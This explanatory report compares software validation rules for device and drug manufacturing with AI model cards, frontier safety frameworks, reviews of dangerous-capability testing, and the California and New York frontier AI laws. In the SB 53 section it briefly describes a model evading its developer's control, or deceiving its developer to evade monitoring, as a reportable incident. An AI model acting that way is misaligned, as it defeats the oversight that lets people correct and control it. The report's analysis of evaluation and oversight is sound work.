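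### What the industry workshops found

ISPE helped run two workshops on CSA in the autumn of 2022. The first drew 60 people and the second more than 80. *Finding the Assurance in Computer Software Assurance* (Wakeham, Vuolo-Schuessler and Wyn, 2024) combines answers from the second workshop with advice from GAMP's leaders. It is mostly a plan for adopting CSA and does not report how finished projects turned out.

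Their article includes a poll from a GAMP webinar in South Asia in the spring of 2024. Of the 71 people who answered, 14% claimed a strong understanding of CSA, 31% had no prior knowledge of it, and 55% were unsure how it differed from computer system validation. When asked about barriers, 83% named a lack of knowledge in their own organisation and 57% named doubts about whether regulators would accept the approach. Fear of inspectors, the main explanation in 2019, came second. The poll covered a small audience in one region, and people often join a webinar because they don't yet know the subject.

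Wakeham and colleagues expected early CSA projects to take more resources than usual while staff learned the method. They also wanted quality departments to oversee the work itself instead of acting as gatekeepers who approve formal documents. A company could easily adopt the new vocabulary without making that change.

### Inspections since the final guidance

FDA inspectors still cite companies for failing to validate software. Two examples come from RegDataLab, a website that republishes FDA data. An inspection in Rockville, Maryland, that ended in November 2025 led to three citations, one under the old software paragraph, 820.70(i), but the FDA classified the inspection as "No Action Indicated". An inspection in Mount Pleasant, Iowa, ended on 5 March 2026, a month after the new regulation took effect. Its only citation was for quality system software that the company had not validated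 before using or changing it. The FDA classified this inspection as "Voluntary Action Indicated", which generally means that the FDA leaves the correction to the company.

These brief entries do not show whether the companies had done too little testing or kept too few records.

Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA official details top observations from QMSR inspections*, reports a talk by Keisha Thomas of the FDA's device centre, who said the agency had carried out just over 100 inspections under the new regulation. Risk management was the most common problem, followed by outsourcing and complaint handling. She did not list software validation among the leading problems, but this is weak evidence that companies had improved. Inspectors cited the old software rule in about 2% of inspections in 2017, and at that rate 100 inspections would produce only about two citations.

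The first warning letters fit the same pattern. The FDA Group counted three letters under the new regulation, all citing risk management. Covington's *Quarterly Medical Device Warning Letters Update* (2026) covers 12 device letters from April to June, 11 of which alleged that a company lacked clearance or approval for a product. Covington, a law firm, summarised the most common allegations, so its figures cannot show how often the letters mentioned factory software.

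The emphasis on risk management may still matter for CSA. Mullen and Petrikovsky (2026) calculate in *The QMSR is Here* that risk management findings, counting both process and records, make up more than 20% of all Form 483 citations. These citations concern the risks of the device, whereas a CSA rating concerns the risk from a software failure in the factory. But a manufacturer that analyses device risks badly may not be much better at analysing software risks, and CSA relies on that analysis.

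Some companies also continue to prepare paperwork for the inspector. Laureen Geniusz, an FDA consumer safety officer, says in RAPS's *FDA officials say risk management is biggest hurdle for inspections under QMSR* that some companies give inspectors procedures that are "not relevant or specific to the process". A Johnson & Johnson attorney told the conference where Thomas spoke that the company was being "more careful" about the language in its internal audits now that inspectors may read them. She said the aim was to present the context accurately.

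### Europe's draft keeps the test script

According to GMP Publishing, European drug regulators planned in 2022 to review the FDA's draft CSA guidance for possible relevance to Annex 11, the part of the EU's manufacturing guide for medicines that covers computer systems. They published a proposed revision of Annex 11 in July 2025 with the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), through which medicines inspectors from many countries work together.

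PIC/S's draft *Annex 11* would still have companies match their validation effort to the risk, but it would require them to document much more of that effort than the FDA suggests for lower-risk device software.

| Subject | FDA guidance on device production software | Draft Annex 11 on drug production systems |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | A statement of intended use | An approved set of requirements, even for software bought ready-made |
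| Planning a test | No test plan for scenario testing or error guessing | Approved plans, protocols and scripts, detailed enough for someone to repeat the test |
| Evidence | A summary may be enough, with system logs preferred to screenshots | Executed test scripts and, "where relevant, screen dumps" |
| Link to requirements | A tester may follow a hunch | A test counts only if the company can trace it to a requirement or specification |

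The draft is also more specific than the FDA's guidance about some hard tests. Under it, companies should concentrate on calculations, alarms, error handling, values at the edge of the permitted range and inputs that the system should reject. In the FDA's spreadsheet example, the tester entered text by accident. A script that properly followed the draft would have included that entry.

ISPE (2025) objected to the draft on 7 October 2025, the last day of the consultation. It argued that requiring repeatable scripts would rule out exploratory testing, which engineers have used for more than half a century, including on safety-critical systems. Many valuable tests look for requirements that nobody wrote down, so a tester cannot trace them to a written requirement. This objection is strong, because if a specification omits the temperature at which a product spoils, scripts based on it will omit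 that temperature too. ISPE also claimed that approving scripts in advance would prevent automated testing. This is harder to accept, because a company can approve an automated script just as it can a manual one, although doing so before every software update would be slow.

ISPE also criticised a clause that tells a company to take ownership of its supplier's requirements document. The company's copy would then be outside the supplier's control and could go out of date when the supplier changed the software.

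Brendan Cuddy of the European Medicines Agency (EMA) told a conference in April that the drafting group had sorted about 2,900 comments on Annex 11 and expected to finish reviewing them over the summer, Paris (2026) reports in *European GMP Regulations*. The regulators had not announced a final text at the time of that report. GMP Publishing reports that the inspectors' work plan gives the fourth quarter of 2026 as the target date for Annex 11 and for a new Annex 22 on artificial intelligence.

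### Annex 22 and the human reviewer

Annex 22 was still a draft on 4 November 2026. It would apply to AI models that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data reliability. For those uses it would allow only models that do not change in operation and always give the same output for the same input, which would exclude large language models. According to Paris, many commenters wanted the regulators to judge such models by their risk instead of banning them.

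The draft of Annex 22 would let a company test a model less if a person makes the final decision. In return, the company would have to include that person's responsibility in the model's intended use, monitor how consistently the person performs, and keep records. These requirements are more specific than the general CSA approach the FDA applies to AI tools used in device production, and the added paperwork would partly replace testing.

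*What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, an article in Pharmaceutical Online by the consultant Sachin Bhandari, describes how a human check of this kind can fail. A drug company had built an AI tool to rate the risk of deviations, which are departures from the company's procedures. Each rating looked reasonable, and the quality team approved them all. After a few months, a periodic review compared the ratings by site and found that the tool had always rated one site's deviations medium or low.

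The company had trained the model at a site that made sterile products, but the site with the low ratings did packaging. When a report lacked words the model had learned, such as "sterile", the model scored the event as low or medium risk, even though some of those events should have been high risk. The approvals were genuine, but nobody could have seen the pattern by looking at one plausible rating. Careful records of each approval would have completed the file without fixing the fault. A test on the packaging site's past deviations could have found the fault before anyone relied on the tool.

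### Why a company may keep the heavier file

Annex 11 covers medicines, so it doesn't apply to companies that make only devices. But many companies make both, and may use the same software to manage training, complaints or documents across the whole business. Just over half of KPMG's respondents said their organisation had a single corporate validation policy. If that policy has to satisfy European drug inspectors, the device factories will probably follow it too.

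Suppose, with invented numbers, that a full validation file takes 100 hours to prepare and a light one takes 30. If both regulators may examine a system, writing a separate file for each would take 130 hours, so the company would do better to write only the full one. The light file saves time only on systems that European drug inspectors will never examine.

The draft allows alternatives to its requirements if a company has "proven and documented" that they give at least as much control. A confident manufacturer could use this clause to defend exploratory testing, though a more cautious one may find that proving this takes longer than writing the scripts. In 2024, before the draft appeared, Wakeham and colleagues argued that regulators outside the United States would accept CSA because they already accepted GAMP.

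### Skilled judgement against checkable records

Supporters of CSA rely on people who know both the software and the product. An experienced tester can follow up an odd result, whereas an automated script, as Wakeham and colleagues point out, takes the same path every time. Inspectors also need judgement to decide whether a manufacturer's low risk rating is reasonable. If companies lack testers with this knowledge, as the 2024 poll suggests many do, they may produce short records of superficial tests.

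A sceptic can rerun a detailed script, an advantage that a tester's skill does not replace. Someone working from a three-line summary of an exploratory test can repeat the general idea but may not be able to reproduce what the tester saw. Wakeham and colleagues accept part of this argument when they discuss suppliers. They would not let a manufacturer rely on a supplier's unscripted testing if the supplier had not documented it, or had used it as a blanket replacement for scripts to save time.

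Neither side has shown how many faults its preferred method finds in factory software, or how many it misses.

### The missing results

Neither KPMG nor Wakeham and colleagues report a change in defects, validation time or recalls under CSA, and the 2025 and 2026 inspection findings do not measure any of these. Wakeham and colleagues proposed some measures and advised companies to record a baseline from projects completed before the companies changed their method. The first two rows below follow their proposals.

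| Measure | What it would show | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Staff hours and time needed to release a system | Cost | It also falls when a company simply tests less |
| Incidents after release in high-risk functions | Fitness for use | It also falls when staff stop recording incidents |
| Serious faults found before release | How much testing uncovers | It also rises when suppliers deliver worse software |
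| Recalls caused by production software | Harm that reached the market | Such recalls may be rare, and may come years after the validation |

One company's figures would seldom be enough. Suppose its systems had 40 serious incidents in the year before it adopted CSA and 30 in the year after. If incidents occur independently, that drop could easily be due to chance. The count would have to fall to about 24 before chance became an unlikely explanation. Manufacturers would therefore need to pool their results, using the same definition of an incident.

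FDA's *Inspection Observations* gives yearly citation counts from 2006 to 2025, excluding forms that inspectors prepared by hand. Researchers could use these counts to check whether software citations changed after the 2022 draft. From 2026, they would have to match the old paragraph to several ISO clauses, some of which also cover other subjects. Even a consistent series would count inspectors' objections, which may be about missing documents rather than inadequate testing.

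A direct experiment would be more informative. Researchers could plant known faults in copies of the same program, then have one group of testers use approved scripts and another use the FDA's unscripted methods, with the same limit on total hours for preparation, testing and records. If the unscripted group found more of the dangerous faults, that would support the claim that CSA improves testing. If both groups found the same number but the unscripted group finished early, the benefit would be saved time.

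## 2018 to 2025: AI model cards and safety frameworks, and what reviewers found in them

Researchers can plant a fault in factory software because they know what the software is supposed to do. A general-purpose AI model can write a poem, debug a program or explain a laboratory method, so there is no single job to test it against. Its developer also has the harder task of showing that the model cannot do certain dangerous things, or that safeguards will stop people from using it to do them. Companies describe their evidence in model cards or system cards, and their policy in frontier AI safety frameworks.

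### From a two-page card to a safety report

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers publish a model card, a document of one or two pages for buyers and users, with each trained model. Makers of electronic components already supplied datasheets with test results, but machine learning had no equivalent. People tended to discover a model's faults after a company had put it to use. For example, Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, found that commercial face recognition systems did not detect her face, and then showed with colleagues that such systems made more errors on darker-skinned women.

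A card would name the model's version and maker, its intended uses and users, and unsuitable uses. It would also describe the test data, the results and any ethical concerns. The most important requirement was to report results separately for different groups of people, and for combinations such as age and sex together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer tests a face detector on 900 photographs of lighter-skinned people and 100 of darker-skinned people. The detector finds 98% of the faces in the larger group and 70% in the smaller one, so its overall score is 95.2%. Separate results would show the poor performance on darker-skinned people that the overall score hides.

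The proposal was voluntary. Mitchell and colleagues expected developers to adapt the model card's sections to their models, accepted that some could not describe their training data, and did not ask companies to reveal trade secrets.

Developers of the most capable models now also use cards to give their grounds for releasing a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, describes publishing the results of pre-release tests in a model card or system card as common practice. The tests for these models include whether the model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. The card, which in 2018 helped a buyer decide whether a model suited a task, has become more like a safety case, and the company has a stake in what the reader concludes.

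### How a safety framework works

Anthropic introduced the safety framework in 2023 with its Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection. Most frameworks since then have followed the same chain of reasoning:

1. The company describes a threat, such as a criminal group using a model to attack a power grid.
2. It sets a capability threshold, meaning a level of dangerous ability at which the threat would become serious.
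3. It tests each new model to see whether the model has reached the threshold.
4. If the model has reached it, or the company cannot rule this out, the company applies a stronger safeguard, such as tighter security, or stops.

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposed a way to grade these policies in September 2024. By then, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each published one, and another 13 companies intended to do so by February 2025. This was mainly because 16 developers at the May 2024 AI summit in Seoul had signed voluntary commitments to publish frameworks.

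*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counts 12 companies that kept the promise and six that did not, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. The total is 18 rather than 16, presumably because some companies joined after the summit.

The companies use different thresholds and responses. The table gives examples from frameworks in force in 2025, as Bengio and colleagues summarise them.

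| Company | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "High": the model could amplify existing routes to severe harm | Apply security controls and safeguards |
| OpenAI | "Critical": the model could open up new routes to severe harm | Halt further development until protections meet a stricter standard |
| Anthropic | AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3): a substantially higher risk of catastrophic misuse | Meet the ASL-3 standards for deployment, security or both |
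| Meta | "High" risk | Do not release the model |
| Meta | "Critical" risk | Stop development |
| Amazon | The model could cause significant public harm if misused | Do not deploy it publicly without suitable protection |

### One biological threshold, from threat to safeguard

For example, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025, the threat was that a person without specialist training could use a model to make and release a biological weapon. The threshold was the ability to give such a person meaningful help.

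Nobody can test this directly, because doing so would mean helping novices build weapons. Anthropic therefore used substitutes, including questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons, and an experiment on how much the model improved people's performance. A model that does badly on such tests probably cannot guide a novice through the real work. Good results are harder to interpret, because a model may answer the questions correctly but be unable to help someone whose cell cultures keep dying.

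Anthropic concluded that Opus 4 might have crossed the threshold and that Sonnet 4 had not. It therefore released Opus 4 under ASL-3, while Sonnet 4 needed less protection. ASL-3 requires safeguards that make attackers with realistic resources "highly unlikely" to consistently extract information that greatly increases their ability to cause a catastrophe.

The tests led to different treatment for two models that Anthropic released together, but a reader of the system card could not easily check the reasons for the difference.

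### Strong results with little explanation

Zach Stein-Perlman reviewed the published safety tests of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (AI Lab Watch, June 2025). The main complaint was that the companies reported high scores on tests of dangerous knowledge and then concluded, usually without explaining why, that the models were not too dangerous.

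The clearest example is OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats, which would put them over its High threshold. It reported four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. On three, o3 equalled or clearly beat human experts. OpenAI considered the fourth nearly saturated, meaning that it could hardly measure further improvement. OpenAI did not explain how it concluded from these results that o3 was below the threshold, or what result would have put it above.

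A reader who sees a model beat experts on three tests needs to know why OpenAI still considers it safe. The company may have had good reasons, since an expert-level score on written questions does not show that a model can teach a beginner to do laboratory work, and it might have had other evidence.

The review found similar gaps at the other two companies. Google DeepMind said that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not consistently or completely help people through the key stages of making a weapon, but it shared results only from six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison. Anthropic gave thresholds for many of Sonnet 4's tests but mostly did not explain what they meant, and Stein-Perlman called two of them absurd. Anthropic also repeatedly noted that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, which is weak reassurance because the less capable model can still be dangerous.

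On cyberattacks, OpenAI argued that its models could not do well enough on professional-level hacking challenges, but one of its products had solved 70% of them. Stein-Perlman was less critical of Google DeepMind's cyber results, which were low enough to suggest safety even though the company had not stated its thresholds.

### What three model reports left out

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) reached a milder version of the same conclusion through a more systematic comparison. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, they compared the reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, a standard they had helped to write for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk. STREAM appeared after the companies had published their reports, so the companies could not have followed it.

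STREAM has 28 criteria, but some are alternatives, so at most 23 apply to any one test. Two of the three researchers usually scored each test independently. All three then settled disagreements and invited the companies to object. Because time was short, only one researcher made the first assessment of the Gemini report.

At least one report met 16 of the 23 criteria in full or in part, and eight of those in full. But no company did nearly as well alone:

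| Report | Criteria at least partly met, out of those that applied |
|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 11 of 20 for a test on laboratory protocols, 8 of 22 for long written questions on biological risk |
| Claude Opus 4 | At most 11 of 23 for any test |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | At most 5 of 19 for any test |

The companies could therefore improve a lot by copying each other. For a virology test, for example, the Gemini report was the only one of the three to give margins of error, but it left out the human scores that the other two included. When Reed and colleagues added human scores to the Gemini results, the model beat experts on three of the six tests and roughly matched them on the other three. The virology comparison favors the model because the experts had answered a harder version of the test.

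None of the reports met the other seven criteria, which included giving a sample question, describing fully how the testers had prompted and equipped the model, and stating which results would have led to a different conclusion. Leaving out such details is sometimes justified, since a sample question about a pathogen could help an attacker. Reed and colleagues suggest removing the sensitive parts, or letting an independent party see the full method and vouch for it.

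Failing to state what would have changed the conclusion is harder to justify. OpenAI sets indicative thresholds internally, and Anthropic publishes thresholds for individual tests, but neither explained how the results would combine to produce a higher risk rating. Reed and colleagues would accept an indicative list instead of a rigid formula, provided the company published it in advance and gave reasons for any later changes.

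This comparison measures what companies reported, so an omission does not prove that a company did not do the work. It also covers only three reports from one spring, chosen because they were among the most detailed available.

### Four faults that look alike in a report

A reassuring system card can be wrong for several reasons, and each needs a different remedy.

| Fault | What goes wrong | Example | Remedy |
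|---|---|---|---|
| No test | The company has no result to support its claim | None clearly documented; a missing model card leaves readers unable to tell | Run the test and publish the result |
| Weak elicitation | The test does not bring out an ability that the model has | Meta's cyberattack tests | Give the model better tools, more attempts and more skilled testers |
| Saturation | Models score so highly that the test cannot tell them apart | A biology test that Anthropic used | Use a harder test |
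| Unconnected conclusion | The result does not lead to the company's conclusion | OpenAI's biology tests of o3 | State in advance which results would mean danger |

The reviews contain surprisingly little evidence that companies failed to run tests. The nearest case is xAI. Stelling and colleagues point out that it released its Grok 4 model without a model card, although it had committed to sharing test results. xAI may have tested the model, but outsiders could not see the tests.

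**Weak elicitation.** Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do. A model may score low because testers didn't give it a tool it needed, or because it stopped too early or put a correct answer in the wrong format. A determined user could fix such problems, so the low score would understate the danger. AI Lab Watch reports that when other researchers repeated some of Meta's cyberattack tests with better elicitation, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Meta's model did not have dangerous cyber abilities, but the tests Meta relied on could not have shown this.

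Testers also got different results when they checked whether models can do AI research. Anthropic gave one version of Claude Sonnet a score of 0.21 on tasks where the independent evaluator METR had got 0.51 from the same version. The next version scored 0.24 in Anthropic's tests, so the difference between testers was ten times the difference between versions. Anthropic warned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. Stein-Perlman also admits that the examples are cherry-picked, because companies publish too little for a systematic study.

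Scores also depend on how many attempts the model gets. Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. A model with a 10% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10) of solving it at least once in ten attempts. A single-attempt score therefore greatly understates the model's usefulness to someone who can recognise a correct answer.

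Safeguards can also hide what a model is able to do. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) finds that outside testers mostly see models with safeguards already in place. If a model refuses to answer a question about a pathogen, the tester learns that the safeguard worked but not whether the model could have answered without it. That ability would matter if someone later found a way around the safeguard or stole the model.

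A mistake in testing an AI model for dangerous capabilities usually makes the model appear safe, so the company has no immediate reason to question the result. This differs from software validation, where a mistake in a script usually makes working software appear to fail and someone investigates.

Anthropic decided that Claude Sonnet 3.7 had saturated one of its biology tests and that the test could no longer rule out dangerous ability. According to AI Lab Watch, Anthropic did not repeat this warning in its report on the Claude 4 models and wrote only that those models were below the test's threshold.

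The format of a test can also hide progress. OpenAI used a version of the virology test in which the model had to pick one correct answer, and o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. The test's developer, SecureBio, later ran a harder version in which the model had to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier version may have reached its saturation point, although 59% is far from full marks. A reader of OpenAI's report would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at virology troubleshooting.

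An example with invented numbers shows why weak elicitation and saturation need different remedies. A reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a model can give dangerous help, as if it had been picked at random from 1,000 models, 200 of which can give such help.

| What the reader learns | Dangerous models (of 200) | Other models (of 800) | Chance that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 200 | 800 | 20% |
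| A low score on a hard test with strong elicitation | 10 | 720 | about 1% |
| A low score on the same test with weak elicitation | 120 | 760 | about 14% |
| A high score on a saturated test | 196 | 720 | about 21% |

Weak elicitation makes a reassuring result much less reassuring, and the remedy is to run the same test better. Running a saturated test more carefully would not help, because nearly every model gets a high score and the score barely changes what the reader believes.

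The **unconnected conclusion** is the best documented of the four faults, since both reviews found it at all three companies. It should also be the easiest to fix, because the company would only have to write down reasoning it presumably already has. If it can't, the tests may have had less influence on the decision than the report implies.

### Tests that gave unwelcome answers

To detect displacement, a reviewer first asks whether the activity could have produced an unfavorable result. Many of these tests did produce one. The November update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were each unable to rule out through testing that a new model might help someone create biological weapons. All three adopted stronger protection as a precaution.

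The companies also published results that did not help their case. OpenAI reported that o3 matched or beat experts on most of its biology tests and that its models were close to a danger threshold. Google DeepMind replaced a low score with one nearly five times as high. Stein-Perlman could criticise the companies' reasoning only because they had published the scores. A company that wanted only to reassure readers could have left out the human comparisons, as some did. Reed and colleagues' overall impression was that model reports had become more detailed.

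The AI reports are quite different from the Nimrod safety case, in which nobody properly assessed the fatal hazard. AI developers have done a great deal of testing, much of it technically demanding. Their reports are weakest in the reasoning from the test results to the decision.

### Whether a bad result would change the decision

Bad test results have changed how companies release models. Opus 4 got stronger protection than Sonnet 4 because of its results. In the cases Bengio and colleagues describe, however, the companies still released the models, with extra safeguards. That may have been the right decision each time, but these cases do not show what a company would do if its safeguards were not good enough.

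Companies should answer that question in advance in their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues, who work or have worked at the risk management organisation SaferAI, scored 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, mostly adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company scored 0% on a criterion its framework did not mention and 100% if it met the highest standard. Anthropic scored highest overall, with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Cohere scored lowest, with 8%, and the median was 18%. The scores are for the frameworks as they stood in 2025, before Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026.

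| Area | Median score | Score for combining the best commitment of any company on each criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The low scores partly reflect the criteria, which Stelling and colleagues call aspirational. AI companies have had a few years to develop methods that took airlines and nuclear operators decades. The last column is a fairer comparison, because at least one company has already made each commitment it counts. The gap is widest for governance, where companies could borrow established practices such as risk committees and internal audit.

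The details help explain why outsiders cannot predict what a company will do. No company sets a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get around them. Companies often say that they "may" take a step, or will take it "as appropriate". OpenAI's leadership can accept the remaining risk, and under the policy that Stelling and colleagues assessed, Anthropic might have relaxed its safeguards if a competitor had released a similarly dangerous model without them. This flexibility has a purpose, since a fixed rule could hold back a careful company while a careless one went ahead, but it also means a bad test result need not lead to any particular action.

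Some companies made their commitments vaguer in 2025. Google DeepMind's older framework defined one threshold relative to the rate of AI progress from 2020 to 2024, such as twice that rate. The newer one refers only to "historical rates". xAI dropped its promise to have outsiders test its safeguards. Neither company clearly explained its change, so outsiders cannot tell whether it had learned something or wanted more freedom.

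Stelling and colleagues scored what companies promised, which may be more or less than what they do. They gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, whereas another scorecard that also counts research and other evidence gives Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. For 16 of the 65 criteria, the best commitment came from a company outside the five with the most capable models. These companies may be setting an example, or they may find ambitious promises easier to make because they are less likely to have to keep them.

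The researchers also recognise that public scoring could encourage companies to make strong commitments mainly for their reputation. Companies would then write for the scorecard, as device makers wrote for the inspector. A company could raise its score by adding a paragraph about risk culture without changing any of its tests.

### What outsiders can check

To check the system and not only its documentation, someone outside the company needs access to the model or enough detail to repeat a test, and companies rarely provide either.

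The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled mainly by researchers at Stanford, scores companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose, from training data to how people use their models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. In 2025, xAI and Midjourney had the lowest scores, at 14 each, and IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history.

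Part of the fall in the average score comes from changes in the indicators and the companies scored. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), this was the first edition to change the indicators, and several became harder to satisfy. The edition also included four companies that had not been scored before, all of which did badly. Without them the 2025 average would have been about 49, so adding them accounts for roughly half of the fall. Other companies changed too, and only nine appeared in both years.

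Some of the decline is probably real. Stanford University (2025) reports that Meta's score dropped from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18, which are large falls even allowing for the new criteria. Some companies stopped disclosing things they had disclosed before. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30%.

The index's findings on testing agree with the two reviews of model reports. Companies disclosed a wide range of tests but often said little about their methods, and outsiders often could not reproduce the results. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. Overlap would inflate scores, so a model would look more dangerous than it is on a test of dangerous knowledge.

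Later work suggests that the reporting problem found in 2025 has continued. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), published in June, describes a tool that gathers test results from scattered sources into one standard record. Its developers applied it to 101,843 results from 5,816 models and found systematic gaps in reporting. The tool covers AI testing in general, so most of these gaps may be unrelated to severe risks.

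Outside testing is growing from a low base. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes it as voluntary and concentrated among a few developers, with large differences in access and rigour. Most of it covers what models can do or tend to do, and little covers how companies make decisions about risk. Encouraging examples include METR's review of Anthropic's assessment of the risk that its models could carry out sabotage, and OpenAI and Anthropic's tests of each other's systems.

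Checks on whether companies follow their frameworks are rarer. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that these checks were limited because most frameworks were new, little information was public and there was no standard outside audit. There was also no established mechanism for checking a developer's decision to accept a risk before release. In the policy that Stelling and colleagues scored, Anthropic committed to a third-party review of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes" about once a year. Such a reviewer could confirm that Anthropic had written the required report on a model's abilities without checking whether the tests behind it were any good, the same complaint Lord Cullen heard about railway audits.

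Even a good outside test covers only the version the company supplied. *Frontier AI Auditing* finds that companies frequently update their systems without giving outsiders access to reassess the risk. Changes made after release can introduce serious defects, as the FDA's recall data showed for device software.

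## 2026: Safety frameworks become legal duties and Anthropic rewrites its own

Until the end of 2025, a US company that broke its own AI safety framework mainly risked its reputation. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026 and lets the state's attorney general sue a large developer that fails to follow its framework. Less than two months later, Anthropic, which had published the first such framework, replaced its own with a very different one. The employee who led the rewrite argued that the old policy had put pressure on the company to find that its models were not dangerous.

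### What SB 53 requires

The law covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose AI model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), as reproduced by AGORA, requires each large developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and to "implement" and "comply with" it. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. An incident counts only if the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or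 serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of unreleased models and the risks of using its models internally. The company must review the framework at least once a year and, within 30 days of making a material change, publish the new version and its reasons for the change.

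A large developer also has to:

- publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model, summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outsiders took part (a system card can serve as the report)
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, normally every three months
- report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury
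- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether it follows its framework, although the law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith

The definition of an incident is narrow. Losing control of a model counts if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring also counts, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

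*Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, as published by Public.Law, sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation for a company that breaks these rules or its own framework, and only the attorney general can sue for it. For a company that barely qualifies as large, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. Kumayama, Levi and colleagues point out in *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* that the law creates no new liability for harm that a model causes.

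The law does close some of the gaps that reviewers found in 2025. A large developer that released a new frontier model without a model card, as xAI did with Grok 4, would now have to publish the same information some other way. Companies may still redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but they have to keep the unredacted information for five years, so investigators can look for it if a dispute arises over what a company knew.

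Employees who assess or manage AI risks also gain protection from retaliation if they report serious dangers or violations. This helps enforcement because outsiders can easily see when a document is missing, but they usually need an insider to tell them that staff skipped a test.

### What the law leaves to the company

SB 53 sets no testing standard. A company must describe how it defines and assesses its thresholds, but it chooses the thresholds, the tests and the results that would count as dangerous. It must summarise any outside evaluators' involvement, but it need not use any. The law encourages, but does not require, companies to match the industry's best reporting practices.

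Suppose a company's framework requires only one test, a multiple-choice biology exam that nearly every recent model passes. The company runs the test, reports the high score and honestly explains why it still considers the model safe. It appears to have complied, even though the test cannot distinguish a dangerous model from a harmless one.

The FDA's old software rule also held manufacturers to their own protocols, but in addition it required the validation to show that the software was fit for its intended use. An inspector could therefore argue that a manufacturer had followed its protocol and still broken the rule because the protocol was bad. Under SB 53, the attorney general would have to argue that the company's statements were misleading, which is harder if the company has been open about how little it tested.

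Lawmakers chose this approach deliberately. A California Assembly analysis calls it "very light-touch" and much narrower than a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed. Leaving tests out of a statute is also practical, because models can saturate a test long before a legislature replaces it.

But because the law penalises companies only for breaking their promises, a specific commitment, such as delaying a release if a model exceeds a stated score, creates a legal risk that a vague one does not. Stelling and colleagues found in 2025 that companies often wrote that they "may" take a step, and company lawyers now have more reason to prefer that wording. AI companies could therefore respond to regulation by promising less, rather than by writing more documents as device makers did.

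In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

### New York and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally much stricter. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The table follows the comparison in Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

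| | SB 53 | RAISE Act as first signed | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on deploying a model that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No | Yes | No |
| Yearly independent audit | No | Yes | No |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
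| Its own whistleblower protections | Yes | Yes | No |

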